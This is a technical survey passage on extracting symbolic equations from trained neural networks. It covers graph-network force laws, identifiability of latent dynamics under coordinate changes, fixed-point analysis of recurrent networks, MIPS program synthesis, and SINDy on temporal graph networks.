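For the out-of-sample test, they removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the whole procedure. The search returned the same form of equation, and they fitted its constants to the remaining halos.

| Mean error | Training halos | Removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This is good evidence that the formula captures a real regularity in the simulation, although it comes from one data set and one kind of split. It also suggests that the formula and the network compute different things, since the network was more accurate than the formula on the training data and much less accurate outside it. A formula can therefore describe a network poorly because it differs from the network in ways that make it a better model of the world.

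### Gravity from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) moved from simulated toy systems to the solar system. They used positions and velocities from NASA's HORIZONS service for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for validation. They call these data observations, but HORIZONS computes them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the data already depended on the law they were looking for.

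Lemos and colleagues gave each body a trainable number to represent its unknown mass, but fixed the Sun's at 1 to set the units. Following Newton's second law, the network divided the sum of the messages for each body by that body's number. It also gave the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite messages, as the third law requires. The network used only relative positions, and the researchers randomly rotated the whole system during training so that no direction was special. They also supplied distances on a logarithmic scale.

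The trained network's average squared relative error was about 0.2% on the validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 4% in acceleration. Its simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. PySR then fitted the edge function at 500 data points, using only the four arithmetic operations. Of more than a hundred million formulas it tried, the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was

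F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the vector between the two bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation.

The first estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula, retrained the masses, and reduced the error to 1.6%. Over the three validation years, the formula with the retrained masses predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any other, such as the small moons Phoebe and Nereid. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on its neighbours. If that pull is negligible, a wide range of masses fits the data equally well, whatever network is used.

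### Matching a neuron by its level sets

Summing the messages pushes them towards a linear relation with the force. Without this effect, a neuron in an ordinary network that tracks a pendulum's energy H might store H³ + H or e^H, and symbolic regression would have to find that function as well as the formula for H.

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, avoid the problem by comparing directions of change. Suppose the neuron's value is f = φ(H), where φ is any smooth invertible function. The gradient ∇f, the list of f's partial derivatives with respect to the inputs, is then

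∇f = φ′(H)∇H.

The factor φ′(H) is a single number at each point, so dividing every gradient by its length removes it, apart from a possible sign. The next step is to search for a short formula whose unit gradients match the neuron's. f and H have the same level sets (the curves along which a function stays constant), and gradients are perpendicular to those curves. With two variables, this is similar to Schmidt and Lipson's ratio of derivatives, but the network supplies exact derivatives, so measurement noise matters less.

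Patel and Wetzel tested the method on Siamese networks, which learn to give similar outputs to two inputs of the same class. When the class is "points on the same trajectory", the network can succeed by computing a conserved quantity. In all 12 experiments they list, the search returned the known invariant up to scale and sign, with small errors in some constants. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + e^(x+1), it found v² + x² + e^(x+1.684), which is twice the energy except that the constant in the exponent should be 1.693.

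The formula the search finds also depends on what the training task required. Networks trained to recognise related matrices tended to learn the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). They learned the determinant only when Patel and Wetzel gave all the matrices in each comparison the same trace, so that the trace could not distinguish them.

The method also relies on the converse, that matching gradient directions imply the same underlying quantity. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gives a proof for smooth functions on a closed, bounded region without holes. The proof also needs each level set to be in one piece. A pendulum that goes over the top can rotate clockwise or anticlockwise with the same energy, so the level set for that energy consists of two separate curves. Let H₀ be the energy needed to reach the top. A neuron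 could store H for clockwise rotation and H + (H − H₀)² for anticlockwise rotation, and its gradients would still point the same way as the energy's everywhere. The search would return the energy but would not reveal that the neuron also distinguishes the direction of rotation.

### How much physics the architecture supplied

The laws recovered from these networks may partly reflect what their designers built in. In a reply that NeurIPS published with the reviews, Cranmer and colleagues accept that the architecture determines the structure of the recovered equation, and that other architectures would give other structures. Lemos and colleagues go further, stating that their result was possible only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They argue that no one can discover a theory without some assumptions.

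These results can reasonably be called scientific discovery, because the architecture specified that pairwise influences add up but not how they depend on distance, mass or charge. Depending on the data, the same design produced inverse, inverse-square and spring laws, and a force that is zero below a distance of 2.

The comparison with Eureqa on raw coordinates overstates the need for the network. Someone who assumes pairwise forces could put sums such as Σⱼ mⱼΔx/r² and Σⱼ mⱼΔx/r³ directly into a SINDy library and fit them without a network. Unknown masses would add little difficulty, because they enter these sums linearly. The network's advantage is that nobody has to list the possible dependences on distance beforehand.

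The defence is much weaker if the goal is to interpret a network someone else trained for another purpose. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the method extends beyond graph networks and natural laws, and the results for standard networks in Cranmer and colleagues' table support that doubt. Those networks had the right architecture and the same data as the bottleneck networks, and mostly predicted about as well. But symbolic regression recovered none of the eight force laws from their unrestricted messages. Transformers lack even the pairwise structure, and the one that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits yielded force laws that didn't resemble Newton's.

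## Why hidden trajectories do not fix one equation (from 2022)

A network that has learned a pendulum's motion could store the angle and velocity, two mixtures of them, or their cubes. Each pair follows a different equation, but all of them can lead to the same predictions. In the graph networks, summing the messages pushed the messages towards a linear function of the force, but most networks have no such constraint.

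Rewriting a law of motion in new variables is an old technique, but the question of whether data determine a symbolic law, even when the variables are known, is more recent. In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first general conditions under which data do so.

### The same motion in other variables

Let s be the true state, with ds/dt = f(s), and let x = g(s) be the recording, which could consist of video frames or a network's hidden vectors. Now describe the system by z = r(s) instead, where r is any smooth map with a smooth inverse. By the chain rule,

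dz/dt = Dr(s) f(s),  with s = r⁻¹(z),

where Dr(s) is the matrix of r's partial derivatives. Substituting for s leaves only z on the right, so z has a governing equation of its own. The decoder changes as well. Instead of g(s) it is now g(r⁻¹(z)), which converts z back to s before producing x. Both descriptions then give the same x at every moment, however long the recording and however little noise it contains. For a system that moves in steps, s(t+1) = F(s(t)) becomes z(t+1) = r(F(r⁻¹(z(t)))), with the same result.

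Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, prove the continuous version and point out that fitting an equation to learned variables therefore does not constrain r. In the SINDy autoencoder's loss, the reconstruction error and both errors in the rates can be zero for either description, so only the L1 penalty and the choice of library can favour one over the other.

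Training may have led an existing network to store r(s) instead of s, and the researcher then makes a further choice of latent coordinates when extracting them from the hidden vectors.

### Three systems and their shortest laws

A preference for short laws sometimes picks the right variables. Take two quantities that decay independently, one twice as fast as the other:

ds₁/dt = −s₁,  ds₂/dt = −2s₂.

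Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives z₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which obey

dz₁/dt = −1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂,  dz₂/dt = 0.5z₁ − 1.5z₂.

The rotated law has four terms instead of two, and its variables appear to influence each other although the underlying quantities don't. Sparsity helps here because the original axes give the shorter law.

It helps only because the two decay rates differ. If both were 1, every rotation would produce another law with two terms. Trenta and colleagues give a nonlinear example with the same problem:

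dz₁/dt = −z₂ + z₁³ + z₁z₂²,  dz₂/dt = z₁ + z₁²z₂ + z₂³.

Any rotation leaves this law unchanged. Substituting z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ − w₂ changes some signs and coefficients but still gives six terms, so counting terms can't show which pair of variables is the right one.

The same thing can happen with a single variable. If ds/dt = −s and z = s³, then

dz/dt = 3s² × (−s) = −3z.

If a positive variable s obeys ds/dt = −s, then any power z = sᵏ obeys dz/dt = −kz. The laws for s and its cube each have one term, so sparsity can't distinguish between them. An L1 penalty can, but it favours the smallest k only because that gives the smallest coefficient.

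Sparsity can also prefer a different variable from the one a scientist would choose. Let s be a population as a fraction of the largest the environment can support, with ds/dt = s − s². As in the Koopman example, a fraction makes the law linear. Put u = s/(1 − s), whose derivative with respect to s is 1/(1 − s)². Then

du/dt = s(1 − s)/(1 − s)² = s/(1 − s) = u.

The new law has one term instead of the original's two. It is correct for populations between 0 and 1, because the decoder s = u/(1 + u) turns exponential growth in u into a population that levels off. But someone who read du/dt = u off a network and mistook u for the population would conclude that the population grows without limit.

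We can shorten the law further by replacing u with its logarithm, which increases at a constant rate of 1. A standard theorem extends this to every smooth system. Around any state that is not at rest, there are coordinates in which one variable increases at rate 1 and the others stay constant. No moving system can have a shorter law, but this law is the same for all of them. In practice, the coordinates have to cover all the recorded states at once, which often rules this out. On a closed loop, for example, a variable that always increases can't return to its starting value.

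Even so, a flexible encoder has a lot of freedom to make the data fit the form of law the researcher picks. *mLaSDI* (2025), which presents a method for fitting latent laws to simulations, notes that a nonlinear autoencoder can often model complex dynamics even when the latent law has to be linear. In such cases, the linearity is partly the researcher's choice.

### Separating the variables first

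Another approach separates the hidden variables before looking for an equation. Causal representation learning does this with extra information, such as recordings of interventions on individual variables. Under its assumptions, each learned variable depends on only one true variable, but it may be any invertible function of that variable, and the order of the variables is unknown.

That rules out rotations, but not replacing a variable s with its cube or with u = s/(1 − s). Trenta and colleagues show the consequences with a predator–prey model whose prey equation is dz₁/dt = 0.67z₁ − 1.33z₁z₂. They separated the variables with CITRIS and applied SINDy directly. When converted back to the true variables, the prey equation had a dozen terms. They then added a small autoencoder for each variable, which could re-express that variable but not mix it with the other, and trained these autoencoders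 to make the law sparse. This gave 0.67z₁ − 1.34z₁z₂. A SINDy autoencoder with no prior separation also produced many false terms, so in this experiment separation and sparsity worked only in combination.

They also prove a limited result about what the combination can achieve. Suppose the true law and the learned law are both polynomials, each true variable is an invertible polynomial function of one learned variable, and no terms cancel by accident. If the learned law has as few terms as the true one, each true variable must be a constant times a power of its learned counterpart. This leaves the power undetermined, as in the decay example. The term count leaves out any factor of an equation that depends only on that equation's own variable. If the right-hand side has no such factor, the relation between the true and learned variables must be affine.

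The proof depends on its restriction to polynomial functions, because a non-polynomial map can connect two different polynomial laws. For example, if dz/dt = 1 and z = arctan w, then dw/dt = 1 + w². Trenta and colleagues' autoencoders use ordinary neural networks, because polynomial ones trained badly, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the method they tested.

### Statistical independence is not enough

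Searching for statistically independent variables often recovers the right ones when the data are linear mixtures of them. If several people speak at once and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the separate voices, though not their order or loudness. ICA fails when the sources are Gaussian, because a Gaussian cloud of equal width in all directions looks the same after any rotation.

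Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that finding independent variables is not enough to recover the original sources from a nonlinear mixture when the samples have no time order. There are always many ways to compute independent variables from such samples, and most produce variables that have nothing to do with the sources.

One recipe, the Darmois construction described in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), works on any two measurements x₁ and x₂ that vary continuously. It replaces x₁ by its percentile among all samples, and x₂ by its percentile among the samples with the same x₁. Knowing the first percentile doesn't help predict the second, so the two are independent. But if x₁ was a mixture of both sources, its percentile is too. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists a second type of construction, which transforms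 the true sources without changing their joint distribution. For example, we can reshape two independent sources into a round Gaussian cloud and rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The cloud has the same distribution as before, so its coordinates are still independent, but each now mixes both sources.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to trajectories, because they have a time order. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews results in which temporal structure or other side information makes the sources recoverable. But the theorem does show that independence alone can't reveal the true variables if we treat each hidden vector as a separate sample.

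### Ten runs with different laws

Hinz, Mauel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fast Coarse-graining and Equation Discovery with Foundation Inference Models*, repeated one experiment ten times. They simulated a particle that moves at random between two wells:

dx = 4(x − x³)dt + √(max(4 − 1.25x², 0)) dW.

The first term is the drift, the average rate of change, which pulls the particle towards x = 1 or x = −1. The second is random noise, and the factor in front of dW, the diffusion, sets its strength. The noise is strongest in the middle and disappears far from it. They turned the simulated positions into a video of a moving spot, as in the pendulum film, and trained an autoencoder to compress each frame to one number. A separate pretrained network, kept fixed, estimated the drift and diffusion of that number.

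Ten training runs from different random weights gave different estimates of the drift and diffusion functions, even after linear rescaling to match the true position. Hinz and colleagues report that the reconstructed videos were equally accurate. Every run also produced two wells and noise that faded at the edges. Some of the spread may be estimation error, since the simulation had only 5,000 steps, but the coordinate-change formula predicts this kind of disagreement. A researcher who had trained only one autoencoder wouldn't have noticed it.

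When the dynamics are noisy, changing coordinates to z = r(x) gives z the drift r′(x)f(x) + ½r″(x)G(x)², where f is the old drift and G the diffusion. At the bottom of a well f is zero, but the second term usually isn't, so a nonlinear change of coordinates moves the points where the drift vanishes. The time the particle spends in each well and how often it switches wells don't depend on the coordinates, so they are safer to compare between runs.

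### One trajectory can fit several laws

Knowing the right variables doesn't always settle the equation. Suppose x and y move around the circle x² + y² = 1 according to

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x.

Multiplying both right-hand sides by x² + y² gives a different law, but the factor is 1 on this circle, so every recorded value is the same. The two laws differ elsewhere, and on a circle of radius 2 the new one gives motion four times as fast. A SINDy library with cubic terms would have the same problem, because the column for y would equal the sum of the columns for x²y and y³.

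Scholl and colleagues generalise this. Suppose F fits the data and H is a nonzero function that equals zero at every recorded state. F + H then fits equally well. Conversely, if two laws fit, their difference is such an H. The data therefore determine the law only if the class of permitted laws contains no such function. On the circle, H = y(x² + y² − 1) is one. The condition gets stricter as the class gets larger:

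| Permitted laws | The data determine one law exactly when |
|---|---|
| Linear | no measured variable is a linear combination of the others |
| Polynomial | no nonzero polynomial is zero on all the data |
| Analytic | no nonzero analytic function is zero on all the data |
| Continuous | the data come arbitrarily close to every possible state |

Analytic functions are those that a power series describes near every point, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials.

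For a single variable with du/dt = F(u), any non-constant trajectory determines F among analytic functions. But one trajectory can fit more than one second-order equation, even if the equations are linear. For example, u = e^(−t) satisfies both u″ = u and u″ = −u′. From other initial conditions, solutions of the first equation can grow exponentially, while solutions of the second never do.

Scholl and colleagues also discuss the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a nonlinear law for waves in shallow water. One of its solutions is a single hump that travels at constant speed without changing shape. A much simpler law, in which waves of every shape travel at that speed, fits the hump perfectly. Two humps of different heights would distinguish the two laws, because the taller one moves faster in shallow water. With only the single hump, a preference for short equations would choose the wrong law.

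They turn their conditions into numerical tests to run on data before trusting an equation. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) extends the tests to noisy data and gives thresholds above which there is too much noise to draw a conclusion.

### Conserved quantities and chaos

The circle is a special case of a wider problem. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that if a system conserves a nonconstant analytic quantity, a single trajectory can never single out its law among all analytic laws. For example, a frictionless pendulum's energy E keeps its starting value E₀. Since E − E₀ is zero along the whole trajectory, we can add any multiple of it to the law without changing that trajectory.

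Chaotic trajectories can determine the law because they visit much more of the space. A nonzero analytic function of three variables can be zero on a surface, which has dimension 2, but not on any set of higher dimension. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so no nonzero analytic function is zero on all of it, and Shumaylov and colleagues prove that the Lorenz law is the only analytic one that fits. A law that is only continuous could fit and still differ from the Lorenz law away from the attractor. In their experiments on a related model, Lorenz-96, predictions outside the training region became accurate only when the motion became chaotic.

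They suspect that benchmarks have hidden the problem because so many use chaotic systems. This is a fair criticism of the tests described so far. All seventy systems in Kaptanoglu and colleagues' SINDy benchmark were chaotic, whereas many of the laws people want to find inside networks, such as those of orbits and pendulums, describe systems that conserve energy.

The paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*, is too strong, however. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a trajectory that spirals into the origin, which is not chaotic but determines its analytic law. Every straight line through the origin crosses the spiral infinitely often, at points that approach the origin. Two analytic laws that agree at all those points must agree along the whole line, and so everywhere. They also acknowledge that methods can succeed on non-chaotic systems by searching a finite or sparse set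 of laws or by using many more trajectories.

For the circle, adding a trajectory on a second circle of different radius, also centered at the origin, is enough to determine the law with a cubic library. A nonzero polynomial that vanishes on both circles must contain x² + y² − r₁² and x² + y² − r₂² as factors, so its degree is at least 4. Larger classes of laws need more trajectories, and the theory of how many is recent. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) studies this question by measuring how far apart the solutions of two laws can get over a given set of starting points.

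Starting a network from unusual hidden states can therefore determine which law holds in given coordinates, but not which coordinates to use, because the change-of-variables formula applies to every trajectory, including those from unusual starting states.

### Sparse linear systems

For linear laws of the form dx/dt = Ax, where A is an n-by-n matrix, earlier work had shown that almost every A can be recovered from a single complete, noise-free trajectory. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, found that this fails for sparse matrices. The earlier result applies to matrices whose entries are all drawn from a continuous distribution, so that none is exactly zero, whereas SINDy assumes that many coefficients are zero.

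A trajectory determines A unless it stays inside an invariant subspace, a smaller flat set of states that the system never leaves once it is there. Some matrices confine every trajectory to such a subspace. Suppose x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ at 6. A constant contribution of 6 to a third variable's rate could then be either 2x₁ or x₂, and the trajectory would be the same. Sparsity doesn't distinguish them either, because both versions have one term.

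Two variables that never change correspond to two empty rows in A. If each entry is zero with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least two empty rows is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is a lower bound on the probability that no single trajectory can determine A. For ten variables, the bound is below 0.01% when half the entries are zero, 29% when 80% are zero, and 91% when 90% are zero. For large n, Casolo and colleagues prove a sharp threshold near p = 1 − ln(n)/n, above which almost all such matrices are unrecoverable and below which almost none are.

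Larger systems can have a higher proportion of zeros before they reach the threshold, but some real networks reach it. Casolo and colleagues cite a poplar gene network with 1,690 genes, in which about 99.7% of the possible connections are absent, above its threshold of 99.6%. A network of 1,222 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* is also above its threshold. Gene networks aren't random matrices or linear systems, so the comparison is only rough.

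To see whether practical methods avoid the problem, they fitted SINDy with a linear library and neural ODEs (networks that learn rates of change) to simulated systems of 3 to 50 variables. They kept only the fits that reproduced the trajectory well. Even among these, the sparser the true system, the more the recovered pattern of connections tended to differ from the true one. SINDy did better on small systems with very few connections, but mainly because thresholding sets most coefficients to zero whether or not the data support it.

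These results concern a single trajectory. A second trajectory with a different ratio of x₁ to x₂ would show which of them affects the third variable.

### What different descriptions have in common

Some features of a system are the same in all its descriptions, and we can safely compare these invariants. One example is the existence of fixed points, the states at which nothing changes. If f(s) is zero, then so is Dr(s)f(s), so the new law has a fixed point in the corresponding place. Periods are also the same, because a trajectory that returns to its starting state after a time T does so in any coordinates. So is the topology of the motion, meaning which trajectories form loops and which approach a given fixed point.

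Changing coordinates preserves the eigenvalues at a fixed point. Near a fixed point s*, a small displacement δ obeys dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at s*. The real parts of J's eigenvalues show how fast displacements grow or shrink, and the imaginary parts show how fast they rotate. In the new coordinates, the displacement is Rδ, with R = Dr(s*), and the matrix becomes RJR⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For instance, the rotated decay law still has eigenvalues −1 and −2, although neither number appears in its equations.

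This requires r to be smooth and invertible at the fixed point. The cube s³ doesn't meet this condition because its slope is zero at s = 0, and the eigenvalue changes from −1 to −3. Converting back takes a cube root, which is infinitely steep at zero, so requiring a smooth decoder would exclude the cube if the data reach the fixed point. In the population example, u becomes infinite at s = 1, so du/dt = u has no fixed point corresponding to s = 1.

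How much of an equation we can interpret depends on how far the assumptions narrow down the coordinates:

| Coordinates known up to | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth map with a smooth inverse | Fixed points and their eigenvalues, periods, topology | Degree, number of terms, which variables interact |
| An affine transformation | All of these, plus polynomial degree and divergence | Number of terms, which variables interact |
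| Reordering and rescaling | All of these, plus which terms appear | Variable names and coefficients |

The Lorenz law from the SINDy autoencoder is an example of the affine case.

Eigenvalues also help to show whether a nonlinear change of coordinates could connect the Lorenz system to the six-term law that Bakarji and colleagues learned from its x alone. Both systems have a fixed point at the centre of each lobe of the attractor and another between the lobes. The published coefficients give these eigenvalues:

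| Fixed point | Lorenz | Six-term law |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of each lobe | −13.9, 0.09 ± 10.2i | −13.9, 0.44 ± 9.6i |
| Between the lobes | −22.8, −2.7, 11.8 | −16, 0, 8 |

The two laws are similar around the lobes, where trajectories circle at nearly the same speed but spiral outwards faster under the learned law. They don't match between the lobes, and no smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse could turn an eigenvalue of −2.7 into 0. The learned law is therefore not the Lorenz system in other variables, at least not near that point, although much of its motion is similar.

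The same kind of check works on Trenta and colleagues' pendulum experiment. They filmed two simulated pendulums that obey z″ = −sin z, and for one of them their method returned

z″ = −0.27z − 0.61 sin(1.05z).

They call the recovered laws nearly identical to the true ones. This formula is a good approximation for moderate swings, staying within 10% of the sine law up to about 1.5 radians, but it would fail for a pendulum that goes over the top. Its only fixed point is with the pendulum hanging straight down. A real pendulum on a rigid rod has another, balanced upright at z = π, where the formula gives an acceleration of −0.75 instead of zero.

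## Equations for the hidden states of recurrent networks (from 2024)

Fixed points and their eigenvalues are the same in any smooth coordinates, and researchers were using them to explain recurrent networks more than a decade before the work on short equations described here. Recurrent networks suit the search for short equations unusually well. The hidden state is a state in the same sense as a pendulum's, because together with the coming inputs it determines everything the network will do. (In LSTMs, a common recurrent design, the state also includes a second vector carried from step to step.) Anyone who has the weights can also write out the law of motion, but for a network of 1,000 units it has about a million coefficients, one for each ordered pair of units.

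The aim is therefore to shorten a law we already have. A researcher can start the network from any hidden state, run it without noise for as long as necessary, and calculate exact derivatives, so the main remaining difficulty is choosing the coordinates.

### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, look for places where the hidden state stops moving and then describe the motion around each one. Their networks run in continuous time, with dx/dt = F(x). Letting such a network run will lead to its attractors, the stable fixed points, but not to its saddles, which pull the state in along some directions and push it away along others. They therefore minimise

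q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and nowhere else. They repeat the search from many starting points on the network's own trajectories and calculate the eigenvalues at each point they find.

They illustrate the search with a two-variable system:

dx/dt = (1 − x²)y,  dy/dt = x/2 − y.

It has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), where both eigenvalues are −1. The third fixed point, at the origin, is a saddle with eigenvalues 0.37 and −1.37. A state that starts near the origin drifts away to one side or the other, and the side determines which attractor it reaches.

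The same thing happened in a trained network of 1,000 units whose task was to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Sussillo and Barak searched from 600 starting points and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To test whether the network used the saddles to switch between memories, they varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse got stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally switched to the new memory.

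Fixed points can explain motion that never comes near them. A second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input value, the state followed a loop around a fixed point that had two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues for these directions, which gives the speed of rotation, closely matched the required frequency.

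A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it needed to keep two numbers in memory. A perfect solution would be a flat sheet of fixed points, one for every pair of numbers. The trained network had only two true fixed points, but it also had a sheet of slow points, where q was at most 0.0001. On this sheet the state drifts so slowly that the stored numbers hardly change before the next pulse arrives. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a set of linear laws, always using the one from the nearest of 2,000 slow points. These laws stored each new pulse accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) but were less accurate at moving the previous pulse into the second slot (0.074).

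This patchwork explains the network, but its 2,000 matrices hold 20 million numbers, far more than the network's 10,000 recurrent weights. A person had to work out the shorter description, that the network keeps the last two pulses and averages them, from the plots and from knowing the task. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the technique would help with more complicated ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later got one encouraging result with sentiment networks.

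### MIPS: from a hidden state to a Python program

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which Michaud and colleagues used to turn a bit-adding network into a program, automates the last step for tasks on whole numbers. One of its tasks, adding the last two numbers in a list, is almost the same as the moving average. The network's hidden states formed a two-dimensional lattice, and Michaud and colleagues interpreted each point as a pair of integers.

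MIPS starts by searching for the smallest network that can do the task. One function, f, computes the next hidden state from the current one and the input, and another, g, computes the output. Five whole numbers set the network's size: the number of hidden units, and the width and depth of f and g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations and trains five networks at each size it tries. It moves up the ranking until one network gets every test answer right, then searches back down for the smallest that does. Sixteen tasks needed only one hidden unit, and the most any task needed was 81. Recalling the number from k steps earlier took k + 1 units, one for each stored number.

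Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because training picks one of many equivalent sets of coordinates. MIPS therefore simplifies the coordinates, in five stages. Suppose the update is affine,

h(t+1) = Wh(t) + Vx(t) + b.

Mixing the hidden variables with an invertible matrix A changes W to AWA⁻¹ and V to AV. The first stage gives the hidden states equal spread in all directions, only to make the next calculation more stable. The second puts W in Jordan normal form, so that the hidden variables influence one another as little as possible. The third simplifies how the input enters, the fourth removes unnecessary constants, and the last rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

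Michaud and colleagues print two programs for a network that adds the last five numbers. Without the simplification, the program has five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as

next b = b − c − d − e + x + 480.

With it, the program is

next a = x, next b = a, next c = b, next d = c, next e = d,

and the output is the sum of the five new values. Working through both by hand shows that they always give the same output. In the first program, the variable e turns out to hold the previous number plus the one four steps back, a quantity nobody would think of storing. The two programs are related by an affine transformation, and all five eigenvalues of the update are zero in both, which is why every input vanishes from memory after five steps.

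After simplifying the coordinates, MIPS turns the hidden states into exact integers or bits. For a single hidden unit with values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. A similar calculation with areas or volumes works in more dimensions. The lattice description isn't unique, because some integer matrices turn one description into another, so MIPS chooses short basis vectors. For bits, it tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four would allow about 2 × 10¹³.

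At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS applies symbolic regression to them. If a table is linear, ordinary regression with rounded coefficients finds the formula. If not, MIPS uses AI Feynman's exhaustive search over short expressions, and it has a separate method for bits. It then puts the formulas into a Python template that contains the loop. For binary addition, the output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two inputs and the carry) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not have shown.

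### What MIPS solved and where it failed

The benchmark had 62 tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the program was right every time. MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model when they ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition, the parity of all bits so far, and three simulations of Newton's laws with integer inputs. Michaud and colleagues claim only that MIPS can solve tasks GPT-4 Turbo couldn't, not that it is better than language models. Even this claim is hard to judge from the comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo saw ten inputs with their outputs and had three attempts, while each MIPS network trained on batches of 4,096 lists for at least 10,000 steps.

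The score of 32 covers only tasks that the networks learned perfectly. Michaud and colleagues dropped the others because they wanted to test the extraction and not the training. At least 15 of the 32 solved tasks require only a fixed weighted sum of present and past inputs, such as the previous number or the sum of the last five. An affine network can do these tasks, and the changes of coordinates are exact for affine networks. MIPS failed on some tasks that seem only slightly harder than ones it solved. It added numbers in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and it kept a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

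Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In one, the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers in the lookup table, so the search for an exact formula fails. A person could often recognize the formula despite these errors. In the other, the network stores a continuous quantity, which no set of integers can describe. This happened in networks that found the most frequent number in a list. The second failure seems more serious for larger networks, because the whole method assumes that hidden states represent integers.

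SINDy and ordinary symbolic regression don't make that assumption, but their results can't be checked exactly. If MIPS has the right table, its formula can be checked against every entry. An equation fitted to continuous hidden states has some error, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

### SINDy on temporal graph networks

Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi (2026), in *Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory*, fitted SINDy to the hidden states of networks that process temporal graphs, whose nodes and connections change over time. Two of their three architectures are recurrent, and the third uses convolutions over time. Guerra and colleagues say they are the first to use SINDy as a general tool for explaining a network's decisions.

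Guerra and colleagues trained the networks to recognise epidemics. They took five records of social contact, simulated an infection spreading along the contacts, and made a second version of each by randomly shuffling the infected nodes at every step. The networks learned to tell the original spread from the shuffled version, mostly with accuracies between 85% and 99%. Because the infections were simulated, the researchers knew which contacts had passed them on.

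They recorded each node's embedding (its hidden vector) over time and reduced the number of dimensions with principal components or a closely related method. They then used SINDy to predict the next embedding of node n from products of its own embedding and its neighbours' embeddings, up to the third degree, such as hₙhₘ and hₙhₘ². A neighbour was any node that had been connected to n at least once, so every mixed term belongs to one edge of the graph. They summed the absolute coefficients of each edge's terms and used the sum as a measure of the edge's importance to the network.

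This importance picked out the contacts that had passed on the infection. The measure of agreement was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contact that transmitted the infection ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the 15 combinations of network and data set, the average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, and on every data set the network without recurrence scored lowest. On recordings of human movement, which had no known answer, the method highlighted sensible body parts, such as the arms when someone changes a weapon.

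The results are useful for ranking edges, but the fitted equation should not be read as the network's governing equation. It has no term for the input, although the input drives the embeddings. It applies the same coefficients to every dimension of a node's embedding and never mixes dimensions, so the fit depends on the axes produced by the reduction. The importance score, like SINDy's threshold, depends on units, so rescaling the embeddings can change the order of the edges.

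The check is also limited because it shows that the edges ranked as important mattered in the simulated epidemic, not that the network relied on them. Guerra and colleagues leave measuring that reliance to future work. Another of their findings shows why the difference matters. With a linear method, they found a quantity in the hidden states that was proportional to the number of infected nodes, and concluded that the network had learned to count infections. But shuffling doesn't change that number, so this quantity can't by itself separate the two classes.

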